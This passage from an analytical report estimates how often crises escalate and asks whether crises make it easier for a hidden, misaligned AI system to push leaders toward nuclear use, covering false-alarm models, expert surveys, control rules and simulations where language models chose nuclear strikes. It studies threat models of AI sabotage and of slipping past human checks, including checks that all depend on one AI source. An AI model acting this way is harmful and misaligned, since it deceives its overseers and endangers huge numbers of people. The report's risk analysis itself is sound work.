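This estimate requires the mean duration, not the median, because the median hides the effect of a few very long crises. Suppose nine crises last 30 days each and the tenth lasts five years. The median is 30 days but the mean is 210, and with λ = 0.5 the crisis share is about 25%. The long crisis accounts for 87% of all crisis days, so a failure at a random time that coincided with a crisis would probably fall during a long confrontation rather than in the most dangerous days of a short one.

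Accidental failures may not occur at random times either, since unfamiliar conditions make errors more likely. If a system were five times as likely to fail on a crisis day as on an ordinary one, and f were 8%, about 30% of its failures would occur during crises. A cluster of AI failures during crises would therefore not by itself be evidence that a system had been waiting for one.

### False alarms that coincide with crises

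Since the Cold War, researchers have studied a similar coincidence, in which a false warning of nuclear attack arrives during a crisis. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from warning to launch and concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, a policy of firing before the incoming missiles land. They assumed that both superpowers would adopt this policy in a serious crisis. Using false-alarm data from NORAD, the North American air-defence command, they estimated about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack during a lengthy crisis.

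That figure applies only once a crisis has begun. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often one would begin, but Barrett and colleagues did. They treated false alarms as Poisson processes and put the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis between 0 and 6%, with 2% the most likely value. The 2% comes from counting one crisis, the Cuban Missile Crisis, in 50 years. They assumed a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days. At the average yearly chance and duration, a crisis is under way about 0.16% of the time, or 14 hours a year. This is far below the shares calculated above, mainly because Barrett and colleagues' definition of a crisis requires something close to the nuclear alert of 1962. Kroenig's list, by comparison, has 13 crises between the two superpowers during the Cold War.

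In the model, a low-level alarm comes from one type of sensor, such as a satellite, and starts an investigation. The alarm becomes serious if another type, such as radar, confirms it. From 1977 to 1983, the United States had between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year and either zero or two serious ones. At those rates, each country would have about eight low-level alarms during a 21-day crisis, but only about 1 crisis in 20 would include a serious alarm.

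The model therefore depends heavily on the further assumption that, during a crisis, a single low-level alarm could count as serious if operators failed to explain it in time. *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler 2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely average time to explain one. American leaders using launch on warning would most likely have about 20 minutes to decide how to respond to missiles that seemed to come from land, but only about three for missiles that seemed to come from a submarine. With those values, operators would fail to explain the alarm in time in about 0.3% of the land cases and 40% of the submarine cases.

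Barrett and colleagues then ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| Assumption about calm periods | Mean yearly chance of launch by mistake | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might also believe a false alarm in calm periods | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe a false alarm only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

Comparing the two means shows that crises account for about half of the modelled risk but less than 0.2% of the time. An hour of crisis is therefore hundreds of times as dangerous in the model as an hour of calm.

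These results depend on guesses at the most important step. No leader has faced such an alarm during a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues let the chance of a launch take any value from 0 to 100% with equal likelihood. If the yearly risk from crises is 1% and a crisis occurs in about 2.7% of years, more than a third of such crises would end in nuclear war by mistake. That share seems too high, though the single historical case cannot rule it out. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to specific values.

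Later historical work also casts doubt on the assumption of launch on warning. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds that it was never the main Soviet option. After an alarm, Soviet leaders could send a preliminary command to ready the launch system, but they would typically wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Soviet procedures were roughly equivalent to American ones, so they probably overstated the danger on the Soviet side. Podvig still considers false alarms significantly more dangerous during a crisis.

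The studies assume that an alarm and a crisis coincide only by chance, so they are a better precedent for accidental AI failures than for a system that waits for a crisis. Barrett and colleagues discuss a nuclear attack by terrorists that one government mistakes for an attack by the other. Their model assumes that terrorists do not time such an attack to coincide with a crisis, but they warn that this assumption may be wrong. If terrorists did wait for a crisis, multiplying the rate of attacks by the crisis share would understate how often the two coincide. The same is true of a misaligned AI system that could wait.

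## How often crises escalate without interference

The unaided escalation probability, p0, is different for each level of violence. Past crises give a fair estimate for fighting between states in general and a rough one for fighting between nuclear-armed states. For the use of nuclear weapons they give only an upper limit, because no crisis since 1945 has led to it. Estimating that probability requires models and expert judgement, and the experts disagree enormously.

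### The share that reached serious violence

For crises of all kinds, an estimator can calculate p0 directly from the ICB data. The International Crisis Behavior Project doesn't break down its announced totals by violence, but anyone can download the system-level file, exclude the intra-war crises and calculate the share of the remaining cases that reached serious clashes or full-scale war. Brecher and Wilkenfeld's variable "escalation or reduction of tension" (OUTESR) is no use for p0, because it records whether the same adversaries had another crisis in the next five years.

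Two rates given earlier allow a rough check on the share of crises that become full-scale wars. Wars between states have begun about 0.52 times a year since 1823, and ICB crises about 4.9 times a year since 1918, which makes one war for every nine crises, or 11%. The two periods only partly overlap, the two lists define war differently, and one war can contain several crises. Still, if an estimator's filtered file gives 1% or 60% for full-scale war, there is probably a mistake in the filtering.

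Below are the shares of nuclear crises that escalated, calculated from the earlier counts. For k escalations in n crises, the spreadsheet formulas BETA.INV(0.025, k, n−k+1) and BETA.INV(0.975, k+1, n−k) give the lower and upper ends of the 95% interval.

| Outcome and period | Crises | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violence by anyone, 1949–2001 | 9 of 20 | 45% | 23% to 68% |
| Nuclear-armed opponents fighting each other, 1949–2001 | 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
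| The same, 1949–2026, low count | 4 of 21 | 19% | 5% to 42% |
| The same, 1949–2026, high count | 6 of 31 | 19% | 7% to 37% |

The last two rows agree because the disputed cases include quiet crises as well as violent ones. The estimate of about one in five therefore depends little on which crises are counted, but a true value half or twice as large could have produced it by chance.

It is more sensitive to how escalation is defined. On the Ussuri River in 1969, the first ambush triggered the crisis, and a larger battle followed thirteen days later. A count limited to crises that began peacefully would exclude this case, but a count of crises in which the fighting got worse would include it. None of these clashes grew into a large war. Kargil is the only one that the Correlates of War project lists as a war between the two nuclear-armed opponents. That is 1 of the 20 crises up to 2001, or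 5%.

The risk of escalation also varies between rivalries. In ICB crises from 1918 to 2010, prior military hostility between two states raised the odds of severe violence by more than half. Raising the odds by half would turn a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) into about 27% (1.5 to 4), rather than 30%. Estimates for a pair of states that has fought recently, such as India and Pakistan, should use a higher p0 than the average and a shorter expected wait.

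### What zero nuclear uses can show

If every crisis has the same independent chance p of leading to nuclear use, the chance that n crises pass without it is (1 − p)^n. The rule of dividing 3 by the number of years also works for crises. If none of the n crises led to nuclear use, the 95% upper limit on p is roughly 3/n, or exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Crises counted | n | Upper limit on p0 for nuclear use |
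|---|---|---|
| All ICB crises, 1963–2021 | 316 | 0.9% |
| Nuclear crises, 1949–2026, high count | 31 | 9% |
| Nuclear crises, 1949–2026, low count | 21 | 13% |
| Nuclear-armed opponents fighting each other, high count | 6 | 39% |
| The Cuban Missile Crisis alone | 1 | 95% |

The top row is misleadingly reassuring because most of those 316 crises could never have gone nuclear. Including them lowers the limit without adding any knowledge about the dangerous ones. The bottom rows contain the crises that matter most, but too few of them to exclude even very high probabilities.

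The best estimate of p lies between zero and the upper limit. The oldest method, Laplace's rule of succession, treats every value of p as equally likely beforehand and gives (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 4.3% for no events in 21 crises. But this starts from an average guess of 50% per crisis, which is implausibly high. Harold Jeffreys's common alternative puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), or 2.3%. This estimate is almost 50% lower although the record is the same, so much of the estimate comes from the starting assumption.

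Eight decades of crises without nuclear use count heavily against the highest values of p0 but hardly help to choose among the lower ones. Someone who initially thought values of 0.1% and 10% equally likely should, after 21 such crises, be about 90% confident in the lower figure. If the two values were instead 0.1% and 1%, confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to 55%.

### Survivorship bias

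Survivorship bias may also make past crises look less likely to escalate than they were. If nuclear wars left nobody to keep records, no researcher would ever find one in the record, however dangerous the crises had been. The size of the bias depends on what share of possible nuclear wars would have left no one to study them.

Suppose each of n crises has a chance p of leading to nuclear war, and s is the chance that someone would still be around after such a war to make the estimate. The chance that a surviving estimator finds no nuclear war in the record is then (1 − p)^n divided by (1 − p)^n + s[1 − (1 − p)^n]. With a p of 10% and 21 crises, that chance is 11% if s is 1, so a record without nuclear war is good evidence against a p that high. If s is 0.1, the chance is 55%, and the evidence is weak. If s is 0, the chance is 100%, and the record provides no evidence about p.

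For most kinds of nuclear use, s should be close to 1. A single weapon fired at a ship or an air base would leave many political scientists alive, and a 2008 expert survey suggests that even large wars would probably leave some. *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (Rethink Priorities, 2019) converts the survey's answers to yearly probabilities of 0.39% for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people and 0.011%, about 35 times lower, for one that causes human extinction. The correction could be larger for an all-out war between the superpowers, because such a war could end research on crises without killing everyone.

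Philosophers also disagree about whether to make the correction at all. Some argue that an estimator's own existence is evidence for a safer world, which would cancel the bias. An estimator can avoid much of this dispute by looking at events that people would survive to record, such as border battles, nuclear alerts and limited nuclear strikes. The record contains the first two but not the third.

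### Four kinds of nuclear crisis

All these calculations use a single probability for every nuclear crisis. The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argue that the probability varies between crises, and that scholars disagree about how dangerous nuclear crises are partly because they have different crises in mind. Bell and Macdonald sort crises by two features.

One feature is the incentive to use nuclear weapons first. It is strong when one side fears losing a small or vulnerable arsenal, when the other side hopes to destroy that arsenal in a single blow, or when a state's strategy depends on threatening first use. The advantage of going first affects what leaders do only if they notice it. The other feature is controllability, the degree to which leaders decide each step themselves. A controllable crisis can still go nuclear, but only if someone chooses to use nuclear weapons.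 Firm command over the weapons, clear red lines and working communications all increase controllability. It falls when conventional forces are likely to hit nuclear forces or get mixed up with them.

| Model | Incentive to strike first | Controllable? | Risk of nuclear use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | Yes | Lowest | Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | Yes | Moderate, by deliberate choice | Kargil, 1999 |
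| Brinkmanship | Weak | No | Moderate, by loss of control | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | No | Highest, by either route | A possible US–North Korean crisis |

Leaders will enter a stability-instability crisis over fairly small stakes because they are confident it will stay conventional, but they will enter a firestorm crisis only when vital interests are at risk. Any dataset should therefore contain many crises of the safest type and few of the most dangerous type, so an average over all of them describes neither type.

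The average risk per crisis can be badly misleading. Suppose that 14 of 20 crises each carry a 0.1% chance of nuclear use, five each carry 2%, and one carries 20%. The average is about 1.6%, which is 16 times too high for the most common type and 13 times too low for the most dangerous crisis. That one crisis accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total risk. There is still a 71% chance that all 20 pass without nuclear use, so a historian could easily look back on them and conclude that nuclear crises are safe.

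Bell and Macdonald attach no probabilities to their four models, which they describe as ideal types with many real crises in between. They put Kargil in the staircase model, but other cases can be harder to assign. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 might also belong there, or it might be closer to the firestorm model because of the Indian strike on the Nur Khan air base. A practical way to estimate p0 is to sort the cases by model first and give each group its own range, though the groups will be tiny and the ranges will come mostly from judgement.

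### Asking experts to climb the ladder

The most careful attempt to collect such judgements is the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which reports on three one-day workshops held in 2024. Each workshop considered four hypothetical crises between the United States and one other country (North Korea, Russia or China), all set in 2029 and each beginning with 25 deaths. The 36 people who completed the exercise included nuclear specialists, country specialists and forecasters with strong track records.

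Participants estimated how likely each crisis was to climb from its starting point through five thresholds:

1. another 100 deaths;
2. a nuclear alert by the adversary;
3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region;
4. nuclear use by the United States;
5. nuclear use by the adversary against a US state.

The estimators had to give the chance of moving from each level to the next, and they could add the chance of skipping levels. Multiplying the chances along each path and adding up the paths gives the probability that a crisis reaches a given level. With invented numbers, if the first three steps have chances of 30%, 20% and 5%, the chance of regional nuclear use is 0.3%. Adding a 10% chance that the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert before another 100 people have died raises the total to 0.8%. Because one skip can more than double the result, an estimator who leaves skips out may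 miss most of the risk.

The answers differed by many orders of magnitude, even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest 15%. In one scenario involving China, the most pessimistic participant's figures implied one all-out nuclear war for about every 11 such crises, while the most optimistic participant's implied a rate some twenty orders of magnitude lower. The Carnegie Endowment had hoped to learn whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than those with China or Russia, but the spread was far too wide to tell. There was no consistent difference between the answers of specialists and forecasters.

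The estimates vary partly because each one multiplies the probabilities of five steps. A participant who gives each step a 10% chance arrives at 1 in 100,000, while one who gives each step a 1% chance arrives at 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold difference on every step becomes a 100,000-fold difference in the result. This is a reason to prefer short chains when estimating p0, and to trust anyone's figure for reaching the top of the ladder less than their figure for reaching the middle.

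Participants also disagreed about how a war would come about. The ladder allows sixteen routes to the top, and on average each participant gave their favourite route 70–75% of their total probability of reaching it. But in every scenario the group had between five and eight different favourites. In one Korean scenario, one participant was almost certain that an attack on a US state would come directly from the opening crisis, while another was certain it would come only after every intermediate step.

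The answers were more consistent on two points. In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought a nuclear war would most likely stop after the adversary used nuclear weapons regionally and was least likely to reach an American state, so p0 should be well above its all-out-war value when it covers any nuclear use. Their figures also implied that, if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40–45% chance it would do so before another 100 people had died. A low death toll is therefore weak evidence that a crisis is still far from the nuclear threshold.

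These figures are an imperfect estimate of p0 for two reasons. The crises began with 25 people already dead, so the estimates apply to violent crises, whereas in many nuclear crises the main opponents never fire at each other. The definition of nuclear use also included a test or demonstration outside a state's own territory. Many participants thought a demonstration was the most likely form of nuclear use, and they would presumably have given lower estimates for an attack on a city.

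Such disagreement also occurs outside workshops. In March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London in the following month, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. Governments still use single figures, such as the American estimate of a 50% chance of Russian nuclear use in autumn 2022. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, that estimate applied if Russian troops were encircled in Kherson, not if Crimea was threatened. Russia withdrew from the city that November, so the condition was never met and the estimate was never tested.

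### Conditional estimates for the United States and China

Many published forecasts are unconditional, whereas p0 is conditional on a crisis. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) gives both kinds of figure, combining expert forecasts in a network of linked probabilities. It puts the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3% overall, 2.0% if China attacks Taiwan and takes control of it, and 1.5% if an attack fails. The forecasters gave a large-scale attack an 11% chance, with a 36% chance of success.

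A war over Taiwan raises the risk surprisingly little. Weighting the two outcomes gives a p0 of about 1.7%, compared with 1.3% for the whole period with or without a war. This is probably because regional conflicts raise the risk in the model by making the United States more likely to deploy nuclear weapons in the region. The chance of an exchange is 3.4% with such a deployment and 1.1% without one. The forecasters put the chance of deployment after a Chinese victory at 38%. Mixing 3.4% and 1.1% in that proportion gives 2.0%, which matches the published figure for a Chinese victory, so the war seems to affect the risk only through deployment. A war between two nuclear powers would surely be dangerous even without a deployment, so Hu and colleagues' conditional figures are best read as low estimates.

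The electrical engineer Martin Hellman used a much shorter chain in his 2008 risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to a crisis like the one over Cuba, one of which did. He then gave such a crisis a 10–50% chance of leading to nuclear use, and nuclear use a 10–50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these estimates gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of full-scale war per year. His 10–50% chance of nuclear use is a p0 for only the most severe kind of crisis. Applying it to all 21 to 31 nuclear crises would give an expected total of at least two nuclear wars since 1949.

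### How close the close calls came

Because nuclear weapons have so rarely been used in war, some researchers count the occasions when they might have been. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 such incidents, including the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far. Their list covers crises, false alarms, accidents with weapons and exercises that looked like attacks. They match the incidents to 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin, which fall into two main groups. In one group, a state intends to strike first, and in the other, it strikes first because it mistakenly believes it is retaliating.

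Baum and colleagues model each state as having an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises and falls with events, and a threshold the inclination has to cross before the state uses them. A close call is a moment when the gap between the two became small. Nobody can measure that gap, even in hindsight, so they assign no probabilities to their incidents. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, American ships dropped depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine that, unknown to their crews, carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. By others, Arkhipov only calmed an angry commander who was never going to fire.

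*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House study by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, argued that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had. Rethink Priorities noticed that accounts of false alarms tend to end the same way, with officers dismissing the alarm because no other system showed an attack. In 1960, for example, an American warning system reported Soviet missiles with 99.9% certainty after its radar picked up the rising moon, and officers realised the mistake when the other systems showed no attack. A sceptic can take this pattern as evidence that the safeguards worked each time, while a pessimist may see a long run of dangerous errors and wonder how long the safeguards will keep working.

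If the 59 incidents other than the war had each carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the chance of escaping all of them would have been about 0.2%. At 1% each it would have been 55%, and at 0.1% it would have been 94%. The record therefore rules out a 10% risk in the typical incident, but one or two incidents could still have carried a 50% chance of nuclear war while the rest were harmless. That is roughly the view of people who fear the Cuban case above all others.

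The list can't supply p0 directly. Many of the incidents happened in calm periods, when there was no crisis to escalate. Others could have caused an explosion without a war. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and one of its bombs went through three of its four arming steps, but an explosion would have been an accident, not an attack. The list is also incomplete, because governments keep recent incidents secret.

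### From yearly risk to risk per crisis

Most published estimates of nuclear war risk cover a period of years. To compare them, an estimator has to convert each to a yearly risk, which for a chance P over T years is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). Dividing P by T is close enough when P is small, but for a 60% risk over ten years it gives 6% a year when the correct figure is 8.8%.

The newest large survey is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, produced in 2024 by Open Nuclear Network with the Forecasting Research Institute. It surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. The PR Newswire announcement of the results, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, defines a catastrophe as an event that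 kills more than 10 million people.

| Estimate | Event | Chance as stated | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical frequency, to 2019 | Any use of nuclear weapons in war | Once in 74 years | 1.4% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | Yearly | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | US–Russian nuclear war by mistake | Yearly | 0.9% (median) |
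| PS21 survey, 2015 | Nuclear exchange between NATO states and Russia | 4.7% in 20 years | 0.24% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters, 2018 | Attack by a state that kills at least one person | 1% by January 2021 | 0.4% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | Nuclear war, combining several sources | Yearly | 1.1% |
| Open Nuclear Network, experts, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
| Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
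| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | US–Chinese nuclear exchange | 1.3% by 2030 | About 0.3% |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the rows arises because they describe different events. A yearly risk of 1.1% amounts to 21% by 2045, four times the experts' 5%, but a war fought with a few small weapons would count toward the first figure and not the second. Rethink Priorities reached its 1.1% by combining estimates that also cover different events, and warns that the figure is deceptively precise. The weakest input is the historical frequency, because the one use of nuclear weapons came when a single country had them and did not need to fear retaliation. Counting from 1949, when a second country had them, there have been no uses in 78 years, which puts the upper limit on the yearly risk at about 4%.

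These figures are yearly risks, not values of p0. If nuclear wars grow only out of nuclear crises, p0 is approximately the yearly risk divided by the crisis arrival rate, λ. At the long-run rate of 0.27 to 0.40 crises a year, a yearly risk of 1.1% gives a p0 of roughly 3–4%. The experts' 0.24% gives 0.6–0.9%, and the superforecasters' 0.05% gives 0.1–0.2%, both for a war with more than 10 million deaths.

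The source's 1.1% is a risk per year. Multiplying it by 0.33 crises a year, as if it were a risk per crisis, gives 0.36% a year, a third of the source's figure. The opposite mistake, treating a risk per crisis as a yearly risk, overstates the yearly risk threefold. Both mistakes are easy to miss because the numbers look alike. Neither affects the result when crises happen about once a year, so a method can seem correct when tested on such a period and still fail on one with fewer crises.

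Some nuclear wars might begin outside a crisis. In Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, about half of the risk came from calm periods. If that share held for nuclear war in general, each p0 above would fall by about half.

A defensible range for the probability of nuclear use in an average nuclear crisis is about 0.1% to 4%, with 1% as a convenient middle value. The record of no nuclear use in 21 to 31 crises fits the whole range, since the chance of such a record is between 73% and 81% at 1% and still between 28% and 42% at 4%. A crisis of the firestorm type calls for a value well above this range, and a border stand-off like Doklam calls for a value near the bottom of it or lower. Any estimate that uses 1% should also give the range, because the two ends differ by a factor of 40.

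## Whether a crisis makes AI interference easier or harder

A crisis can be very dangerous without giving a misaligned AI system a way to make fighting more likely. If some kind of crisis leads to fighting 20% of the time whether or not a system interferes, p1 minus p0 is zero, and the system gains nothing by waiting for one. A crisis is useful to the system only if interference could change what leaders believe or do before anyone noticed and corrected it. There are good arguments both that crises make this easier and that they make it harder.

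### Why it might be easier

People check less when they are in a hurry. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that time pressure pushes people towards fast, intuitive judgement. They also tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. According to AI Frontiers, American officials considered many of their most dangerous options in the first few days of the Cuban Missile Crisis and later discarded them. Leaders with only twenty minutes to decide would have had to choose from those early options.

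Haste does more harm when people rely on automated analysis. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop looking for mistakes in it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov trusted his own judgement over the output of a warning system, but a duty officer with a more impressive system might not. The danger is probably greatest soon after a tool is introduced, when users think it works better than it does. Experience usually corrects this, but nobody has data from real nuclear attacks to train or test a warning system on, so misplaced trust could last a long time.

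Requiring a human to approve each decision may not help much. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a human rights commission of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). She said AI has cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and she doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation in time.

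Investigators may also struggle to find out what went wrong. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs, and that the reason can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the US military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to wrongful strikes on civilians. If the military struggles to trace the cause of one strike, it would have even more trouble tracing the cause of a war. The Federation of American Scientists recommends audit logs and independent review for AI in systems close to nuclear decisions. Both would help after a crisis, but leaders may not have time to use them during one.

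Leaders in a crisis already expect hostile acts, so they may be more likely to believe a false report of one, as Barrett and colleagues assumed in one version of their model.

### Why it might be harder

In a crisis, senior officials, their staffs and allied governments all want to know where a strange report came from, whereas in peacetime it may reach only one tired analyst. Leaders are also unlikely to follow an AI's advice blindly against their own judgement, as AI Frontiers argues. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a nuclear launch.

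Important warnings also have to agree with other evidence, and officers usually recognised the false alarms described earlier by checking for that agreement. A hidden AI system that corrupted one source would face the same check unless the other sources depended on it too.

Governments can ask each other what is happening, and outsiders can step in, as the US vice-president did when he called India's prime minister in May 2025. Asking works as a check only if the two sides believe each other, and in that crisis India retaliated even though Pakistan denied a drone attack.

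Military caution is another obstacle. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that many predictions of nuclear danger from AI require armed forces to act against their own interests. Commanders want reliable weapons and test them strictly, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. In 2016, for example, the head of US Air Force Global Strike Command said he wanted a crew on the new B-21 bomber, especially because it would carry nuclear weapons.

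According to the article, this caution is likely to vary between countries. A state that is confident its nuclear forces would survive an attack has little reason to automate in risky ways, while one that fears losing them in a first strike may accept more risk to gain time. If so, interference would be easiest in the crises that Bell and Macdonald call firestorms, which are already the most likely to lead to nuclear use.

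Officials in a crisis look for deception, but they expect it from the adversary and may be slower to suspect an AI tool that their own side has bought, tested and used for years.

### How the checks combine

The arguments on both sides concern the checks that false information must pass before a leader acts on it. A crisis can weaken each check and also add new ones. The figures below are invented.

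| Situation | Checks | Chance that each one misses the error | Chance that all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period | 4 | 20% | 0.16% |
| Crisis, with one check skipped | 3 | 30% | 2.7% |
| Crisis, with two checks added | 6 | 30% | 0.07% |
| Crisis, with six checks that rely on one source | 6, but in effect 1 | 30% | 30% |

Skipping one check and weakening the rest makes an undetected error about 17 times as likely as in the calm period. Adding two checks makes it less than half as likely, even though each check is worse than before. In the last row, the checks are not independent, because all six officials read summaries from the same AI system and so together provide only one check.

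A single crisis can contain more than one of these situations. India took 15 days to respond to the Pahalgam attack in 2025, which left time for many checks, but it answered the reported drone attack within hours. So whether the crisis made interference easier depends on which of the two decisions an AI system tried to influence. An estimator should ask whether each check would still work if the AI's output were wrong.

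### What the rules on human control cover

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 is weaker than a legal guarantee of human control, although commentators often cite it as one. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* contains a "sense of Congress", which is an expression of opinion, and a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One of these safeguards is "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section creates no offence or penalty.

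The principle concerns "execution", so if false analysis persuaded a president to order a strike and officers carried out the order by hand, they would have complied with it. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, but this doesn't ensure that the human could recognise bad information.

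The November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control over the use of nuclear weapons was only a political commitment, and Biden left office two months later. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) still counts the United States and China among the seven nuclear-armed states that have affirmed human control in some form, a group that leaves out only Israel and North Korea. AI Frontiers argues that the agreement was easy to reach because neither leader would ever have considered handing over the decision. If so, the agreement is little evidence of how much either government will rely on AI for advice.

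Congress has considered stronger rules. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4784, would ban using AI to decide a nuclear launch, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee that approved the bill also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and the Senate had not advanced it by October, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

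The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a separate bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, comes closer to addressing hidden influence. It covers weapon systems in which AI recommends targets or courses of action, and would require a named commander to keep control and the military to record how each target was chosen.

| Rule | Standing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy of the Biden administration | Human role in informing and executing nuclear decisions |
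| Biden–Xi agreement, 2024 | Political commitment | Human control over nuclear use |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Enacted statement of policy | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out a president's decision |
| S. 4784, fiscal year 2027 | Bill, blocked in the Senate in July 2026 | Would ban the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Bill, introduced in June 2026 | Would require human control and records where AI recommends targets or actions |

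### Simulations with models as leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

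At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war was rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made its chosen action more extreme, and Gemini chose it once. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

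GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Limited time is part of ICB's definition of a crisis, so this result is the most relevant to windows. It suggests that a model that seems restrained in tests without deadlines may not be restrained in a crisis. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

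The 95% figure is the share of games that included at least one nuclear strike, not the share of decisions that were strikes. It is easy to misread in accounts such as AI Frontiers', which reports that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each one had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95% of games would include at least one.

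Jensen and colleagues measured individual choices instead. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, drawing partly on the ICB and dispute data. In each escalation scenario, the model had to recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, shuffled the order of the options, and put every question to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across all topics.

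| Measure, escalation questions only | Result |
|---|---|
| Nuclear threat or nuclear use | 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model |
| Nuclear use alone | Under 2% for every model |
| All five runs gave the same answer | 43% of questions |
| Some runs chose a nuclear option and others did not | 24% of questions |
| Nuclear threat or use when advising North Korea | 31% of answers |
| Nuclear threat or use when advising the United States | 10% of answers |

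Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike clearly raised the rate of nuclear answers for only three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points.

The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks from their headline numbers, because a 2% chance of nuclear use per decision would still produce at least one nuclear strike in nearly half of all games with 31 decisions. The rest of the gap is probably due to the studies' designs. Payne's models played to win, remembered earlier betrayals and often faced defeat, while the models in the benchmark answered single questions.

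If an honest adviser gives unstable answers, recommending a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next, its users will find it hard to tell deliberate distortion from ordinary variation. They may also learn to ignore the adviser, which would reduce the influence of any misaligned system acting through it. Consistency does not guarantee safety, since Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

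### Why these results say little about hidden influence

In both studies the models either made the decision or openly recommended one. A hidden system in a real crisis would have to act through people who have their own views, other advisers and a strong wish to survive. The simulations included no such people, so they left out the checks that the disagreement is about.

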